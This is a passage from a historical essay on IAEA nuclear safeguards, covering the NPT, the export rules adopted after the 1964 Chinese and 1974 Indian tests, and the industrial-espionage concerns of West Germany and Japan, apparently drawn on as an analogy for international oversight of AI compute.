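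A more basic question was whether "all" meant all the material in the country or only what the country had reported. South Africa's delegation proposed that inspectors check only reported material and whatever came from it. The Hungarian delegate, Otto Lendvai, objected that each state could then decide what to declare, and most delegations agreed. According to Roehrlich, the outcome was that the agency would rely on states' declarations but have the right to scrutinise them. An account drawn up this way covers all of a country's material only if the first declaration is complete.

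### What inspection achieved before the treaty

Safeguards appear to have been workable before the NPT. By June 1964 the agency had safeguards agreements with 11 states, covering 36 reactors. By June 1970 it had agreements with 32 states, covering 78 reactors (68 for research and 10 for power), two small reprocessing plants, and two plants of other kinds. The older rules applied to all 82 facilities, because the NPT had entered into force only that March and the committee had just begun to write the model agreement.

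Whole-country inspection was possible without the NPT. Euratom had a comprehensive system in 1958. Mexico put its entire nuclear programme under IAEA safeguards in September 1968 to comply with a treaty banning nuclear weapons from Latin America. The agreement used the INFCIRC/66 rules, which had always let states volunteer their entire programmes, though hardly any did.

It's hard to show that inspection before 1968 stopped anyone from making a bomb. Fischer, writing in 1997, knew of two countries that had clearly violated IAEA safeguards, Iraq and North Korea, and both cases came to light in the 1990s. The lack of known violations in the 1960s could mean that inspection deterred cheating, or equally that a government wanting a bomb could build an uninspected plant instead of cheating at an inspected one. Also, most of the inspected facilities were research reactors, which usually make far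 less plutonium than power stations.

The more solid achievement was the experience inspectors gained. In 1967, for example, ten inspectors rehearsed at a reprocessing plant in New York State, the first such plant the agency had inspected. Fischer credits the INFCIRC/66 years with doing much to prepare the agency for the NPT, and Roehrlich describes the change in 1970 as the result of a gradual transformation. Safeguards on individual plants therefore worked before the treaty, in the sense that inspectors could do the job they had agreed to do, but inspectors couldn't draw conclusions about a country as a whole, except in a few willing countries.

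### What the treaty added

The NPT's main addition was a legal duty to accept inspection of all of a government's peaceful nuclear activities, current and future. Before the treaty, a government usually accepted inspectors in return for a particular reactor or shipment, and it could build the next reactor itself and keep them out. States that had ratified the treaty by the time it entered into force had to begin negotiating with the IAEA within 180 days and finish within another 18 months. The treaty also barred all its members from exporting nuclear material or specified equipment to countries without nuclear weapons unless IAEA safeguards would apply there.

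Coverage grew more slowly than the timetable suggests. By June 1971 the agency was negotiating 29 of the new agreements, but the countries with the largest civil industries held back, partly because they feared industrial espionage. The agreement with Euratom and its five members without nuclear weapons came into force in February 1977, and Japan's in December of that year. By 1987 the agency had safeguards agreements of some kind with 96 states, three times as many as in 1970.

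Spending on safeguards had started to rise before the treaty took effect, from $354,000 in 1965 to $1,272,000 in 1970, or from about 4 to 10 per cent of the agency's regular budget. The whole regular budget then grew from $12 million in 1970 to $79 million in 1980. Those totals are not adjusted for inflation and include the agency's other work, so only part of the growth can be due to the NPT. The Safeguards Committee kept inspection in the regular budget, which all members pay for, but recommended limiting poorer countries' share of the cost.

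### Who stayed outside

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT. The agency inspects certain plants in these countries under the older type of agreement, as in the imagined country with two reactors. At the end of 1995, these older agreements also applied in Cuba, which had not joined the treaty, and in Algeria, which had joined but had not yet concluded its comprehensive agreement. France and China also stayed out at first, although the treaty would have counted them as nuclear-weapon states.

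The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. That meant the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. They promised not to help other countries get nuclear weapons, but Article III does not require them to accept inspection of their own material. This exemption has a certain logic, because the treaty was meant to keep the number of nuclear-armed countries at five. Counting civil plutonium also can't show that a country has no bomb programme when it is known to have one that the treaty allows.

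The political reason was probably more important. Fischer recalls that for many years nobody seriously proposed IAEA safeguards in countries with nuclear weapons, except at a few reactors the United States volunteered so the agency could test its methods. Smaller countries complained that the arrangement entrenched the superpowers' dominance. Roehrlich notes that in the 1940s Western governments had themselves thought it "completely unrealistic" to expect any nation to renounce atomic weapons without an assurance that all nations would be prevented from using them. The NPT asked most countries to renounce them without that assurance. Ozga (2001), in *The Principles of Nuclear Control*, finds that the governments that settled for national inspection knew how much their compromises might weaken it, but thought an imperfect system was better than none.

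## What the Chinese test of 1964 and the Indian test of 1974 changed

China exploded its first nuclear device on 16 October 1964, and the NPT opened for signature less than four years later. India exploded its first on 18 May 1974, and within a year the main nuclear exporters were meeting in London to agree on terms of sale. If the tests caused these reforms, governments can found an inspectorate with modest powers and strengthen it after a shock, without waiting for a catastrophe. This matters for premise 1 because IAEA inspections covered whole countries only after the NPT.

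The order of events proves little by itself. Diplomats are always negotiating something, so some agreement will follow almost any alarming event. Stronger evidence would be that a government changed its position soon afterwards and its officials gave the event as their reason. Secret documents are more reliable than speeches for this, since a politician can use a frightening event to justify what he already wanted. If officials had drafted the measure before the event, the shock may have sped it up or helped it past an obstacle, but it didn't supply the idea.

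### China and the turn towards a treaty

American analysts expected the Chinese test and tried to forecast its date, according to documents published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. By the summer of 1964 they had satellite photographs to help them. Most of the government was calm about the prospect. Only one Pentagon office took an alarmist view, projecting 100 million American deaths if the United States fought China in 1980.

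The Chinese test changed American forecasts of how other countries would react. In a June 1963 estimate, intelligence analysts had judged that a Chinese test probably wouldn't lead India to start a weapons programme, and that Japan would be more reluctant than most countries to start one. In January 1965 a presidential committee told Lyndon Johnson that both might be close to deciding to build the bomb.

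Miller (2015) argues in *Nuclear Dominoes, US Nonproliferation Policy, and the NPT* that the fear of one country's bomb leading others to build their own turned the United States towards a treaty. Earlier new nuclear powers had been great powers whose main adversaries already had the bomb. China was poor, and its test put a nuclear weapon in a region that had none, so more governments had reason to want one and to think they could make one. The CIA concluded in *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* that the device used uranium-235, but acknowledged serious gaps in its knowledge. If that conclusion was right, a poor country had managed the hardest step, producing the fissile material.

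When France tested a bomb in 1960, the American response was nearly the opposite. In January 1963 President John F. Kennedy's government offered France the same missiles it had offered Britain, on condition that the missiles be assigned to a NATO force. A country's first nuclear test evidently shocks other governments only if they think it changes what happens next.

Until 1964, American policy on the spread of nuclear weapons depended on who was getting them. Eisenhower had been willing to consider arming allies. In 1961 a senior State Department official suggested helping India get the bomb before China, and as late as June 1964 Secretary of State Dean Rusk was asking whether anyone had seriously studied giving India nuclear weapons. The biggest obstacle to a nonproliferation treaty was an American plan for a Multilateral Force, a nuclear-armed fleet that NATO allies would control jointly.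 Soviet diplomats feared that the fleet would give West Germany some control over nuclear weapons, and repeatedly made clear that there would be no treaty while the plan survived.

After the Chinese test, Johnson wanted a "higher-level, harder look" at the problem. Within six weeks he had appointed a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense. The committee considered four policies, ranging from tolerating the bomb in some countries to making its containment the first concern of American foreign policy and trying to roll back existing arsenals. Gilpatric soon opposed any exceptions. He thought that an Indian bomb could lead to a Pakistani one, then an Egyptian and an Israeli one, and that a Japanese bomb could lead West Germany and Italy to seek their own. By mid-December Johnson had told American officials to stop pressing for a binding agreement on the fleet.

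Gilpatric's group, formally the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, reported on 21 January 1965. Its members had disagreed at first, but they now unanimously believed the United States should try to stop any further spread. They thought the world was "fast approaching a point of no return" and that a rush of new weapons programmes might begin within months. They wanted the widest possible treaty, with strong pressure on countries such as West Germany, India, Israel and Sweden to join, and they did not want talks to wait until NATO had settled its arguments about the fleet. They also recommended giving the IAEA a larger budget and broader responsibilities, and trying to get every supplier to sell nuclear materials and plants only under safeguards.

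Johnson didn't immediately adopt this advice. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting quotes his National Security Advisor, McGeorge Bundy, warning him that Rusk had "real doubts" about the recommendations. Bundy added that for this reason there would be no public discussion of the report. But the United States later dropped the fleet and concluded the treaty.

The idea of a treaty came before the Chinese test. In August 1964, two months before the test, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had drafted a paper recommending a treaty and tighter export rules. It warned that there might soon be ten nuclear-armed states, and then twenty. The agency was already reacting to the test it expected. Its draft met resistance inside the State Department, largely over the limits it would place on the fleet. Four months later the president, who could settle the dispute, had moved some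 way towards the agency's side. The test seems to have drawn his attention to it.

Nikita Khrushchev also fell from power in Moscow in the week of the test, and Gilpatric's committee thought the change of Soviet leadership might create an opening for joint action. The domino forecast was at best premature. No rush of new programmes followed within months, and Japan has never built a bomb. Perhaps the treaty and American pressure prevented a wider spread, or perhaps the analysts of 1963 had been more accurate. Either way, officials acted on their fears, as they had in 1953 when they overestimated the Soviet bomb.

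### What had already happened by 1964

The proposal for a treaty was several years old. Fischer credits Ireland with formally suggesting one around 1958, and in 1961 the UN General Assembly passed an Irish resolution calling for an agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff had wanted the United States to abstain, because such an agreement would interfere with sharing weapons with allies. The United States voted for the resolution anyway and kept its plans for sharing. Supporting the resolution required very little of governments, so it's poor evidence that they were ready for a treaty.

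The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 better explains the superpowers' cooperation on nuclear arms than China's test does. Fischer dates their search for common ground to the aftermath of the crisis, and in 1963 they agreed on a treaty banning all nuclear tests except underground ones. The Soviet Union also changed its position on IAEA safeguards in June 1963, sixteen months before China's test, so the test can't explain that change.

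But the crisis did not persuade the United States to give up the fleet. In July 1963, when the American negotiator Averell Harriman was about to leave for Moscow, Rusk insisted that support for the fleet continue because dropping it would "wreck NATO". The crisis helps explain why the two governments could negotiate at all, and the Chinese test helps explain why the American government became willing to give up the fleet for an agreement.

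Some political scientists give the Chinese test a smaller role. Miller discusses Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's argument that the superpowers wanted a treaty because allies with bombs stop obeying, as the United States had learned from France and the Soviet Union from China. Dane Swango argues that the treaty's real targets were West Germany and India, and that its equal treatment of all countries without bombs was a façade. The test could still have mattered under both accounts, because it made an Indian bomb more likely and confirmed China's independence from Moscow. A treaty also needed Soviet consent, and Miller's evidence, which is almost entirely American, is a poor guide to why the Soviet Union gave it.

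### A reactor outside the count

The plutonium in India's 1974 device came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied. The United States had supplied its heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. Heavy water slows neutrons while absorbing few of them, so a reactor can run on natural uranium, without an enrichment plant. India had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but the IAEA did not inspect it. This was partly because Canada and India had made the deal before the agency existed (Stewart, 2025, *Finally a functional regime*).

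India called its test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The United States had its own programme, Project Plowshare, to find civilian uses for nuclear explosives. Nine years before the Indian test, Gilpatric's committee had advised against encouraging other countries to take an interest in peaceful explosions, because a country could develop weapons under cover of such a programme. The NPT dealt with this by forbidding its non-nuclear members to make nuclear explosives of any kind, but India had not joined.

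A month after India's test, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger admitted to Canada's foreign minister, Mitchell Sharp, that American safeguards had been "lousy" as well. Sharp asked what he should tell Argentina and Egypt, which also wanted nuclear energy, and Kissinger apparently had no answer.

Neither China nor India broke a comprehensive safeguards agreement, because none existed in 1964 and India never signed one. The agency kept no account of the plutonium from CIRUS, so there was no shortfall for its inspectors to detect. CIRUS was like the south reactor in the imagined country, except that foreigners had supplied it. The two tests therefore exposed gaps in what inspectors were allowed to count. They can't show how well counting works in a country where inspectors are entitled to count everything. Iraq was such a country, so the discovery of its secret programme in 1991 was much more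 damaging to the agency.

### What the exporters did after 1974

Canada suspended its nuclear cooperation with India within days of the test and ended it permanently in 1976. This response is the easiest to attribute to the test, because India directly used what Canada had supplied.

Most of the work behind the first collective response to the Indian test was done before the test. The NPT's export rule covers equipment "especially designed or prepared" for handling or making fissile material, but the treaty does not define the phrase. From 1971 a group of exporting countries met in Vienna under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, to draw up a list. The Zangger Committee's *History* records that they agreed on it in 1972. It is called the "trigger list" because exporting anything on it triggers IAEA safeguards. The buyer must also promise not to use the material for explosives, and not to re-export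 it to a country without nuclear weapons unless that country accepts safeguards on it.

Two years later the governments still hadn't formally put the list into effect, partly because they were waiting for France. According to the Australian Embassy in Vienna's *Cablegram from Embassy in Vienna to Department of Foreign Affairs* (1974), sent nineteen days after the Indian test, nearly everyone in the group now wanted to act quickly without reopening the lists, and the Americans saw no point in waiting longer for the French. In August eight governments, including the United States and the Soviet Union, sent the letters reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Members Regarding the Export of Nuclear Material* (1974). The test affected the timing of this measure but not its content.

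The Indian test's role in creating the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) is less simple. The NSG's *Why was the NSG created?* traces the group's origin to the test, and Stewart dates the idea to a discussion between Kissinger and his planning staff ten weeks afterwards. But the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) includes an earlier proposal. On 25 March 1974, nearly eight weeks before the test, a committee of American officials recommended talks with other suppliers about enrichment and reprocessing technology. The Zangger list didn't cover technology, and France, a major exporter, belonged to neither the Zangger Committee nor the NPT.

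Kissinger might not have acted on that recommendation without the test. He and President Richard Nixon had been dismissive of the NPT, and in June 1974 a senior State Department official complained that nonproliferation had lost high-level support. Kissinger endorsed talks with suppliers sixteen days after the explosion and decided in August to go ahead. But he told his staff that he didn't want the United States "charging around the world, like Don Quixote", when other countries had more to fear from new nuclear powers. He was also under pressure from competition among reactor exporters and from American negotiations over sales to Israel, Egypt and Iran, which had begun before the test.

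France agreed to take part only after months of secret talks. Its diplomats worried that the group would look like a cartel of the nuclear "haves". Kissinger assured them that the group would decide by consensus, keep its meetings confidential and leave existing contracts alone. Seven governments, including the Soviet Union's, met in London in April 1975 and had agreed on guidelines by November. Buyers would have to promise to guard their plants against theft and not to make nuclear explosives. Suppliers would sell listed items only under IAEA safeguards, and would show "restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. The IAEA published the guidelines in February 1978, by which time fifteen governments had adopted them.

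The suppliers could not agree whether a country that bought one reactor should have to open all its nuclear plants to inspectors. Canada wanted this condition, known as full-scope safeguards. France refused because it would in effect impose the NPT's obligations on countries that had rejected the treaty. French officials argued that the existing rule, under which safeguards follow imported material and whatever is made from it, could achieve practically the same result. It could not have done so in the imagined country, whose home-built reactor used nothing imported. Under the guidelines, India would have had to admit inspectors to CIRUS, but it could have built another reactor beside it and kept them out.

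The United States later imposed the stricter condition by itself, through its Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which required full-scope safeguards for American nuclear exports. Ozga attributes such unilateral action to compromises in the original system, which gave some governments less assurance than they needed. The suppliers as a group didn't adopt the condition until 1992. The full group didn't meet between 1978 and 1991, and the discovery of Iraq's programme, together with France's decision to join the NPT, finally led the suppliers to agree.

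### Refusing to sell

The trigger list and the suppliers' guidelines use the nuclear chokepoint differently from material accountancy. An inspector counts plutonium to notice if some goes missing, while an exporter who refuses to sell a reprocessing plant hopes to keep the plutonium from being separated at all. Supply control doesn't require a countable stock, only that the buyer can't easily make the item or get it elsewhere, so it can cover things that can't be weighed, such as designs and know-how.

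The two methods can also support each other, because exporters can make inspection a condition of sale. The IAEA acquired many of its first inspections this way. For premise 3, this means a chokepoint could be useful even if what passes through it proved hard to count, but it would then support an export-control club rather than an inspectorate.

Pakistan's programme shows how supply controls can block one route to weapons material but not another. Under American pressure, France agreed to cancel the sale of a reprocessing plant, and told Pakistan so in March 1977. But Pakistan was already working on enrichment, with centrifuge designs the engineer A. Q. Khan had obtained from Urenco, a European enrichment company. Pakistan's buyers looked for components with ordinary industrial uses, which the guidelines did not cover. One was the inverter, which controls the electricity supply to a motor.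 Factories use inverters for many purposes, but some high-frequency models can also drive centrifuges.

British officials knew as early as 1976 that Pakistan might be trying to buy inverters. The suppliers' group stopped meeting before it had seriously discussed such goods, so Britain approached other governments one at a time. It listed five countries believed to make suitable inverters, six that possibly did, and another group, including India, China and the Soviet Union, that it decided not to approach. By 1978 Pakistan had working centrifuges. Stewart blames the lack of a functioning forum for the delay in coordinating controls. A forum would probably have helped, but Britain's list suggests that an embargo on inverters also needed far more cooperation than one on reprocessing plants, because a dozen or more countries could perhaps sell an inverter and very few could sell a reprocessing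 plant.

Even a complete embargo cannot stop a country that can make what it needs. George Vest, the American official who led much of the work on the guidelines, told Kissinger that they closed many loopholes but could not prevent "indigenous" development. Poorer countries also saw the group as a cartel formed to hold them back, and its members published the guidelines partly to answer that suspicion.

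### When matters went badly

Fischer described a paradox in the IAEA's first forty years. Governments with advanced nuclear industries tended to keep the agency at a distance while nuclear energy was doing well, but agreed to give it more to do "when matters went badly". His examples are the discoveries that Iraq and North Korea had violated their safeguards agreements, and the reactor accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986.

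The Chinese test fits this pattern fairly well, because the treaty it encouraged greatly enlarged the agency's work. The Indian test fits less well, because although exporters demanded IAEA safeguards on more of their sales, they gave the agency no new power to look for uninspected plants and held their own discussions outside the agency.

Crises do not explain every reform. Exporters agreed on the content of the trigger list in 1972, and the model agreement for inspecting whole countries came out of ordinary committee work. Ozga also finds that governments have gradually become more willing to accept international controls as their economies have become more connected.

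The record is mildly encouraging for a body founded without a disaster. The IAEA gained the right to inspect whole countries after a frightening test, without anyone having been attacked. Premise 1 still holds in the weaker form that the agency's founding already suggested. The record also suggests that advance work helps. When the shocks came, officials already had a draft treaty policy, an agreed trigger list and a proposal for talks among suppliers. If they had started from nothing, they might have missed the period when reluctant governments were willing to listen.

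But each reform came too late to stop the country that had prompted it. China kept its bomb, and the NPT recognised it as a nuclear-weapon state. India kept its plutonium and its knowledge of how to build a device. Governments could learn this way because one more country with the bomb, however dangerous, left them able to tighten the rules for the next. An AI agency could rely on the same process only if its first serious failures were also survivable.

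## West German and Japanese fears of industrial espionage

The NPT would have been worth little without West Germany and Japan. Both had large civil nuclear industries but no nuclear weapons, and their neighbours remembered the Second World War and wanted them watched. Both countries objected to the inspections. They feared that inspectors from rival countries would learn how their companies made nuclear fuel, enriched uranium and reprocessed used fuel, and take that knowledge home. The treaty would let their competitors in countries with nuclear weapons keep inspectors out.

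Governments had worried about foreign inspectors before the treaty existed. Fischer recalls that many were taken aback, even shocked, to realise that foreigners would have to examine their most advanced research and industry. He describes some of the resulting restrictions, which date from 1961, in *Nuclear Safeguards* (2007). The agency had to give at least a week's notice of a routine inspection. The host government could choose the inspectors' arrival airport and route, and could send officials with them everywhere.

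### What a visitor might learn

In 1967 British representatives reported deep concern in the capitals of all six Euratom countries, according to the Wilson Center's summary accompanying Thomson's British memorandum *German Views on Non-Proliferation* (1966). Officials there feared that the IAEA would take over Euratom's powers and that inspectors representing the nuclear-weapon states would use their access for commercial espionage.

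The *Cablegram from Mission to the United Nations to Department of External Affairs* (1968), a secret Australian document, reports a conversation in New York in which Swidbert Schnippenkötter, a senior West German diplomat, said that worries about industrial espionage were now a dead issue. His colleague Rolf Ramisch disagreed, saying that German industry still considered espionage a major concern in fuel fabrication and processing, because small adjustments to the fuel could matter a great deal economically in the long run. He added that some American companies shared the concern.

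Ramisch's argument is plausible. A change to the fuel that cut its cost by 1 per cent would save one power station little in a year, but would save dozens of power stations a lot over thirty years. A competitor who learned of the change could copy it without paying for the research. Schnippenkötter's remark is also informative, because he was a determined opponent of the treaty and had every reason to keep raising a good objection. If he no longer considered this a live issue, he probably thought the negotiations had dealt with most of it. Ramisch was describing what the companies still believed.

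Japanese industry had similar concerns. Ryukichi Imai of the Japan Atomic Power Company set them out in *Safeguards* (1971), by Ungerer and four other negotiators who had helped write the NPT's inspection rules. Imai wanted the agency to treat the nuclear industry as a set of closed blocks, so that "proprietary information within each block can remain undisturbed". He didn't want safeguards to become "Big Brother's watch over everybody's shoulder". Above all, he wanted every country to get the same treatment, which for Japan meant terms as good as Euratom's.

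### Unequal treatment and the bomb

Inspections would interrupt work at German and Japanese plants but not at their competitors' plants. This was a complaint about fairness, which a government could make without believing that inspectors were spies.

A once-secret history released by the U.S. Department of State (2018) shows how much fairness mattered to America's allies. In September 1967 the Soviet Union offered a compromise text for the treaty's article on inspection. When American diplomats showed it to their NATO allies, the Italian ambassador and his West German counterpart, Wilhelm Grewe, called it discriminatory. Grewe found the American draft less objectionable, partly because the United States and Britain had already told their allies that they would accept inspection of their own civil plants. Canada was willing to reconsider its objections if the two governments made this promise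 publicly. Inspecting American plants would not protect a German company's secrets, so allies who cared about the offer must have cared about equality as well as espionage.

Some evidence suggests that West Germany may have had a less respectable motive, which was to keep open the option of building a bomb. Schnippenkötter told the Australians that, in the German view, the treaty's ban on "manufacture" should allow any nuclear work short of assembling a weapon. According to a National Security Archive headline, American intelligence estimated in 1966 that West Germany could produce enough fissile material for a weapon within two years. But that estimate isn't evidence that West Germany intended to do so, and Schnippenkötter's reading would also have protected enrichment and other civil work that German companies wanted to do for profit.

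There is better evidence that West Germany wanted a share in its allies' weapons. *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration* (2018), an earlier part of the same American history, records that in 1964 Foreign Minister Gerhard Schröder would renounce acquiring nuclear weapons only once the Multilateral Force existed. When Thomson asked the head of the German planning staff about a treaty in October 1966, the official's conditions concerned joint nuclear defence and the status of East Germany, not industrial espionage.

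Besides commercial espionage, West German opponents of the treaty feared that the Soviet Union would use it to spy on their country for political control. In July 1968 Finance Minister Franz Josef Strauß, the most prominent of these opponents, sent Foreign Minister Willy Brandt a paper that he said came from "French friends" (*Letter, Minister Franz J. Strauß to Federal Minister of Foreign Affairs*). It warned that Soviet officials could monitor German research under cover of the IAEA and then intervene to stop it.

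Otto Hauber's secret Foreign Office note, *Note requested by the Federal Chancellor* (1968), is fairly strong evidence that West Germany was not planning to build its own bomb, because he wrote it for his own government. Hauber wrote that if West Germany refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it would still be bound by its 1954 promise not to produce nuclear weapons. Its allies would enforce that promise more strictly, so refusing would leave it less freedom in nuclear matters. The Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969* concludes that West German governments supported the principle of non-proliferation, even though one American diplomat could not find a single supporter of the treaty among the 50 or 60 top politicians and officials in Bonn.

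Fischer mentions that some East Asian countries were as apprehensive about Japan as West Germany's neighbours were about West Germany. Their suspicion is weak evidence of Japan's intentions, but an enrichment or reprocessing plant brings its owner closer to a bomb whatever the owner intends. Other governments therefore could not treat the demand for industrial freedom as purely commercial.

### Measuring at the doors

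The technical answer to the espionage objection came largely from the Nuclear Research Centre at Karlsruhe in West Germany, under Wolf Häfele and Karl Wirtz. That answer relied on the fact that a fuel factory can change the shape and chemistry of uranium but not the amount.

Suppose a factory makes fuel by a secret process. Over several months, 1,000 kg of uranium enters as powder, 900 kg leaves as finished fuel and 60 kg leaves as scrap, so 40 kg should be left inside. The operator stops work and brings whatever remains to a measuring station, where inspectors check that it comes to 40 kg. They have accounted for all the uranium without learning how hot the furnace was, how the machines pressed the pellets or what the company added to the powder.

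Diplomats called this "black box" inspection. Inspectors measure at strategic points, which Myron Kratzer of the US Atomic Energy Commission, another contributor to *Safeguards*, described as the places where they can most easily measure, contain or observe nuclear material. Instruments can do some of the work there, so fewer people walk around the plant. The operator still has to reveal the relevant parts of the plant's layout, because uranium could leave without passing a measuring point if the factory had a back door that the inspectors didn't know about.

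The method also depends on accurate measurement. In the 1968 conversation, Ramisch put the uncertainty of the agency's system at 1 to 2 per cent and said that this share of the plutonium forecast for 1980 would be enough for several hundred weapons. The Australians who reported the conversation thought most of that plutonium would be unsuitable for weapons. Ramisch thought the figure made it urgent to develop black-box inspection. But an inspector who can't see inside the box has only the measurements to go on, so the uncertainty is also a reason to be cautious about the method.

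Diplomats wrote the Karlsruhe approach into the preamble of the NPT, in which the parties support the principle of safeguarding the flow of nuclear material with instruments "at certain strategic points". Fischer notes that this language was not binding. But it gave West Germany and its partners something to cite when binding rules were later written.

The approach also fits into an argument negotiators were already having over whether safeguards should cover nuclear material or whole plants. The Soviet Union wanted plants included. William Foster, the chief American negotiator, answered that it was the material that could be used to make bombs. Rules that cover a plant give inspectors a reason to look at its machinery, which they can ignore if the rules cover only the uranium. Likewise, inspectors might be able to count AI chips without seeing a developer's code, but checking what the chips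 compute might expose it.

### The offers to open American and British plants

President Johnson made the American offer public on 2 December 1967, the 25th anniversary of the first controlled nuclear chain reaction. He said the United States would let the IAEA inspect all its nuclear activities, "excluding only those with direct national security significance", once safeguards applied under the treaty. The N.Z. Press Association (1967) reported that the offer covered private as well as government plants. Britain made a similar offer. President Jimmy Carter later explained that Johnson had wanted to show that safeguards "would not work to any nation's commercial disadvantage".

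The offers had almost no value for catching cheats, since the treaty let both countries keep their bombs. Inspecting an American power station also took time that an inspector could have spent in a country where the count mattered. The two governments were offering to share some of the inconvenience of inspections and the risk to trade secrets.

It was also incomplete, because France, another competitor, did not sign the treaty, and the Canadian ambassador had told his NATO colleagues that the Soviet Union would not accept safeguards. Werner Ungerer, West Germany's representative to the international organisations in Vienna, wrote in *Safeguards* that the new rules had largely dispelled fears of discrimination. He thought these fears could disappear entirely once material in civil use was adequately safeguarded in the nuclear-weapon states too and everyone had seen how the IAEA behaved in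 practice.

### The terms agreed in Vienna

West Germany and Japan would not ratify the treaty until they knew what inspection would involve, so the Safeguards Committee of 1970–71 had to satisfy them. It met 82 times and agreed on every difficult point without a vote. Bruno Straub, a Hungarian scientist, chaired it for part of that time. Some NATO governments had doubted that the job should go to someone from a communist country, but Fischer thought he did it outstandingly well.

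The United States, the Soviet Union, Canada and most of Eastern Europe wanted inspectors to have extensive access, while the other industrial countries without nuclear weapons wanted to limit it. Japan first proposed that the IAEA check only whether a government was running its own system for controlling nuclear material, not whether that system's findings were right. The agency would then have had to trust the government it was supposed to check. The United States and the Soviet Union insisted on independent measurements, and Japan and the Euratom countries accepted them.

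In return, they got a set of protections in INFCIRC/153. IAEA Bulletin's *Ready for negotiation* (1971) and the five negotiators describe the main ones:

- Routine inspections cover only the strategic points and the plant's records.
- A government gives the agency only the information that safeguards require.
- If one step in a process is commercially sensitive, the government can ask for a separate accounting area around it. Inspectors then measure what enters and leaves that step.
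- A government can refuse a particular inspector or withdraw its acceptance later, although the agency can take the matter further if refusals keep happening.
- The rules set a maximum amount of routine inspection for each class of plant.

The IAEA document also requires the agency to take "every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets" that it learns. Communist countries got the same promise. The agreement printed in East Germany's law gazette, Gesetzblatt der DDR (1972), requires the agency to arrange inspectors' visits in a way that protects industrial secrets.

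The limits on inspection time gave little protection to the plants with the most valuable secrets. A small research reactor might get one visit a year, but the maximum for a commercial reprocessing plant or a plutonium fuel factory allowed inspectors to be there continuously, because the material was far more dangerous. Companies running such plants therefore had to rely on the strategic points and the agency's discretion to keep their methods secret.

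Some of the agreement depended on ambiguous wording. Kratzer wrote that the agency would select the strategic points in advance, but Ungerer wrote that the agency and the government would define them together. Imai admitted that delegates had not always shared "the same understanding" of what they were writing. The delegates left much of the detail to later arrangements, so a government that disliked the general rules could still bargain over how they applied to each of its plants.

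### Euratom, Japan and ratification

The Euratom countries began their own talks with the IAEA by asking for near-exemption. Their negotiators had apparently agreed that Euratom would carry out the inspections required by the NPT, and that the IAEA would only make spot checks on Euratom. Fischer says this arrangement had no basis in the treaty, and the IAEA refused.

After long negotiations, the IAEA and Euratom signed a compromise on 5 April 1973. Each agency would apply its own safeguards, and a protocol would coordinate their inspections to avoid needless duplication. Euratom's inspectors would always spend more working days at each plant than the IAEA's, so an organisation to which the West German government belonged would do most of the inspecting at German companies' plants.

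Japan wanted the same terms and largely got them. It had no regional organisation, so the special protocol would take effect only if Japan built a national system as independent and technically effective as Euratom's. IAEA negotiators maintained that both arrangements were made for purely technical and organisational reasons. Fischer calls this "a convenient fiction", because the real purpose was to get West Germany and Japan to ratify.

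It worked, but slowly. West Germany signed the NPT in November 1969, soon after Brandt became chancellor, and ratified it on 2 May 1975 together with the other Euratom countries that had no nuclear weapons. Japan ratified it on 8 June 1976. Negotiators were still settling the detailed arrangements for some European plants in March 1979, more than ten years after the treaty opened for signature.

The protections were probably necessary for ratification. Ungerer thought that if the committee had failed, some countries would have found it difficult or impossible to ratify. But the protections were not the only reason for ratification. According to Fischer, the NPT's export rule meant in practice that the United States could not legally keep supplying fuel for West German, Italian and Belgian reactors until those countries ratified. Hauber had warned about the fuel supply in 1968. He had also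 warned that the Soviet Union considered a German signature indispensable for better relations, which Brandt wanted.

This is better evidence than the early agreements for single reactors for premise 4, that states would accept having the stock counted. Rich countries with many industrial secrets accepted a count of all their civil nuclear material. They did so after getting rules that protected most of those secrets, and when refusing would have endangered their fuel supply.

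### Leaks, and the price of secrecy

The agency did not keep all its information confidential. In 1975, as part of its understandings with Japan, it set up an advisory group on safeguards, which proposed an annual report on how well inspections were working. Only the secretariat and member governments were supposed to see this Safeguards Implementation Report, but Fischer says it has often leaked and critics have quoted it selectively to discredit the agency. In 1981, after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, Americans who had recently been IAEA inspectors joined a public argument about whether safeguards would have detected misuse of the reactor in time (*INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years*, 1997).

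Neither case involved the industrial espionage that German industry had feared. The annual report concerned the agency's own performance, and any member government could have leaked it, since they all received it. The former inspectors were criticising safeguards and did not sell a manufacturing process. However, espionage is hard to rule out, because a company whose rival copied its fuel might never learn how, and would have little reason to announce the loss if it found out.

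The protections had a more obvious drawback. Fischer writes that two of the limits on inspectors "proved crucial". One restricted them to strategic points during normal operations, and the other restricted them to plants that the government had declared. The first was a reasonable compromise, because inspectors could still measure the material without seeing the rest of the factory.

Restricting inspectors to declared plants is harder to defend. Governments had some reason to want this limit, since inspectors looking for hidden plants might ask to enter any factory or laboratory in the country. But the limit protected secret weapons programmes as well as trade secrets. INFCIRC/153 allowed special inspections with wider access if the government consented or the Board decided that access was urgent and essential. The agency would first have needed some reason to suspect a place that was missing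 from the accounts. Iraq had accepted these rules, and the agency's inspectors went on checking its declared plants while it built a weapons programme elsewhere.

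## How inspectors account for uranium and plutonium

Material accountancy gives inspectors a figure to compare with their measurements of uranium at the doors of a factory. The factory's operator keeps records of how much nuclear material should be present, the government reports the totals to the IAEA, and inspectors check the records against the material itself.

The IAEA says its staff carried out more than 3,000 inspections and other checks at over 1,300 nuclear plants and smaller locations in 2024. Each place averaged two or three that year, so the method has to work while nobody from the agency is there. The IAEA also says that funding for safeguards has not kept pace with demand. The checks covered 190 states. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that in eight of them, the agency vouches only for selected plants or items.

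### Setting up the account

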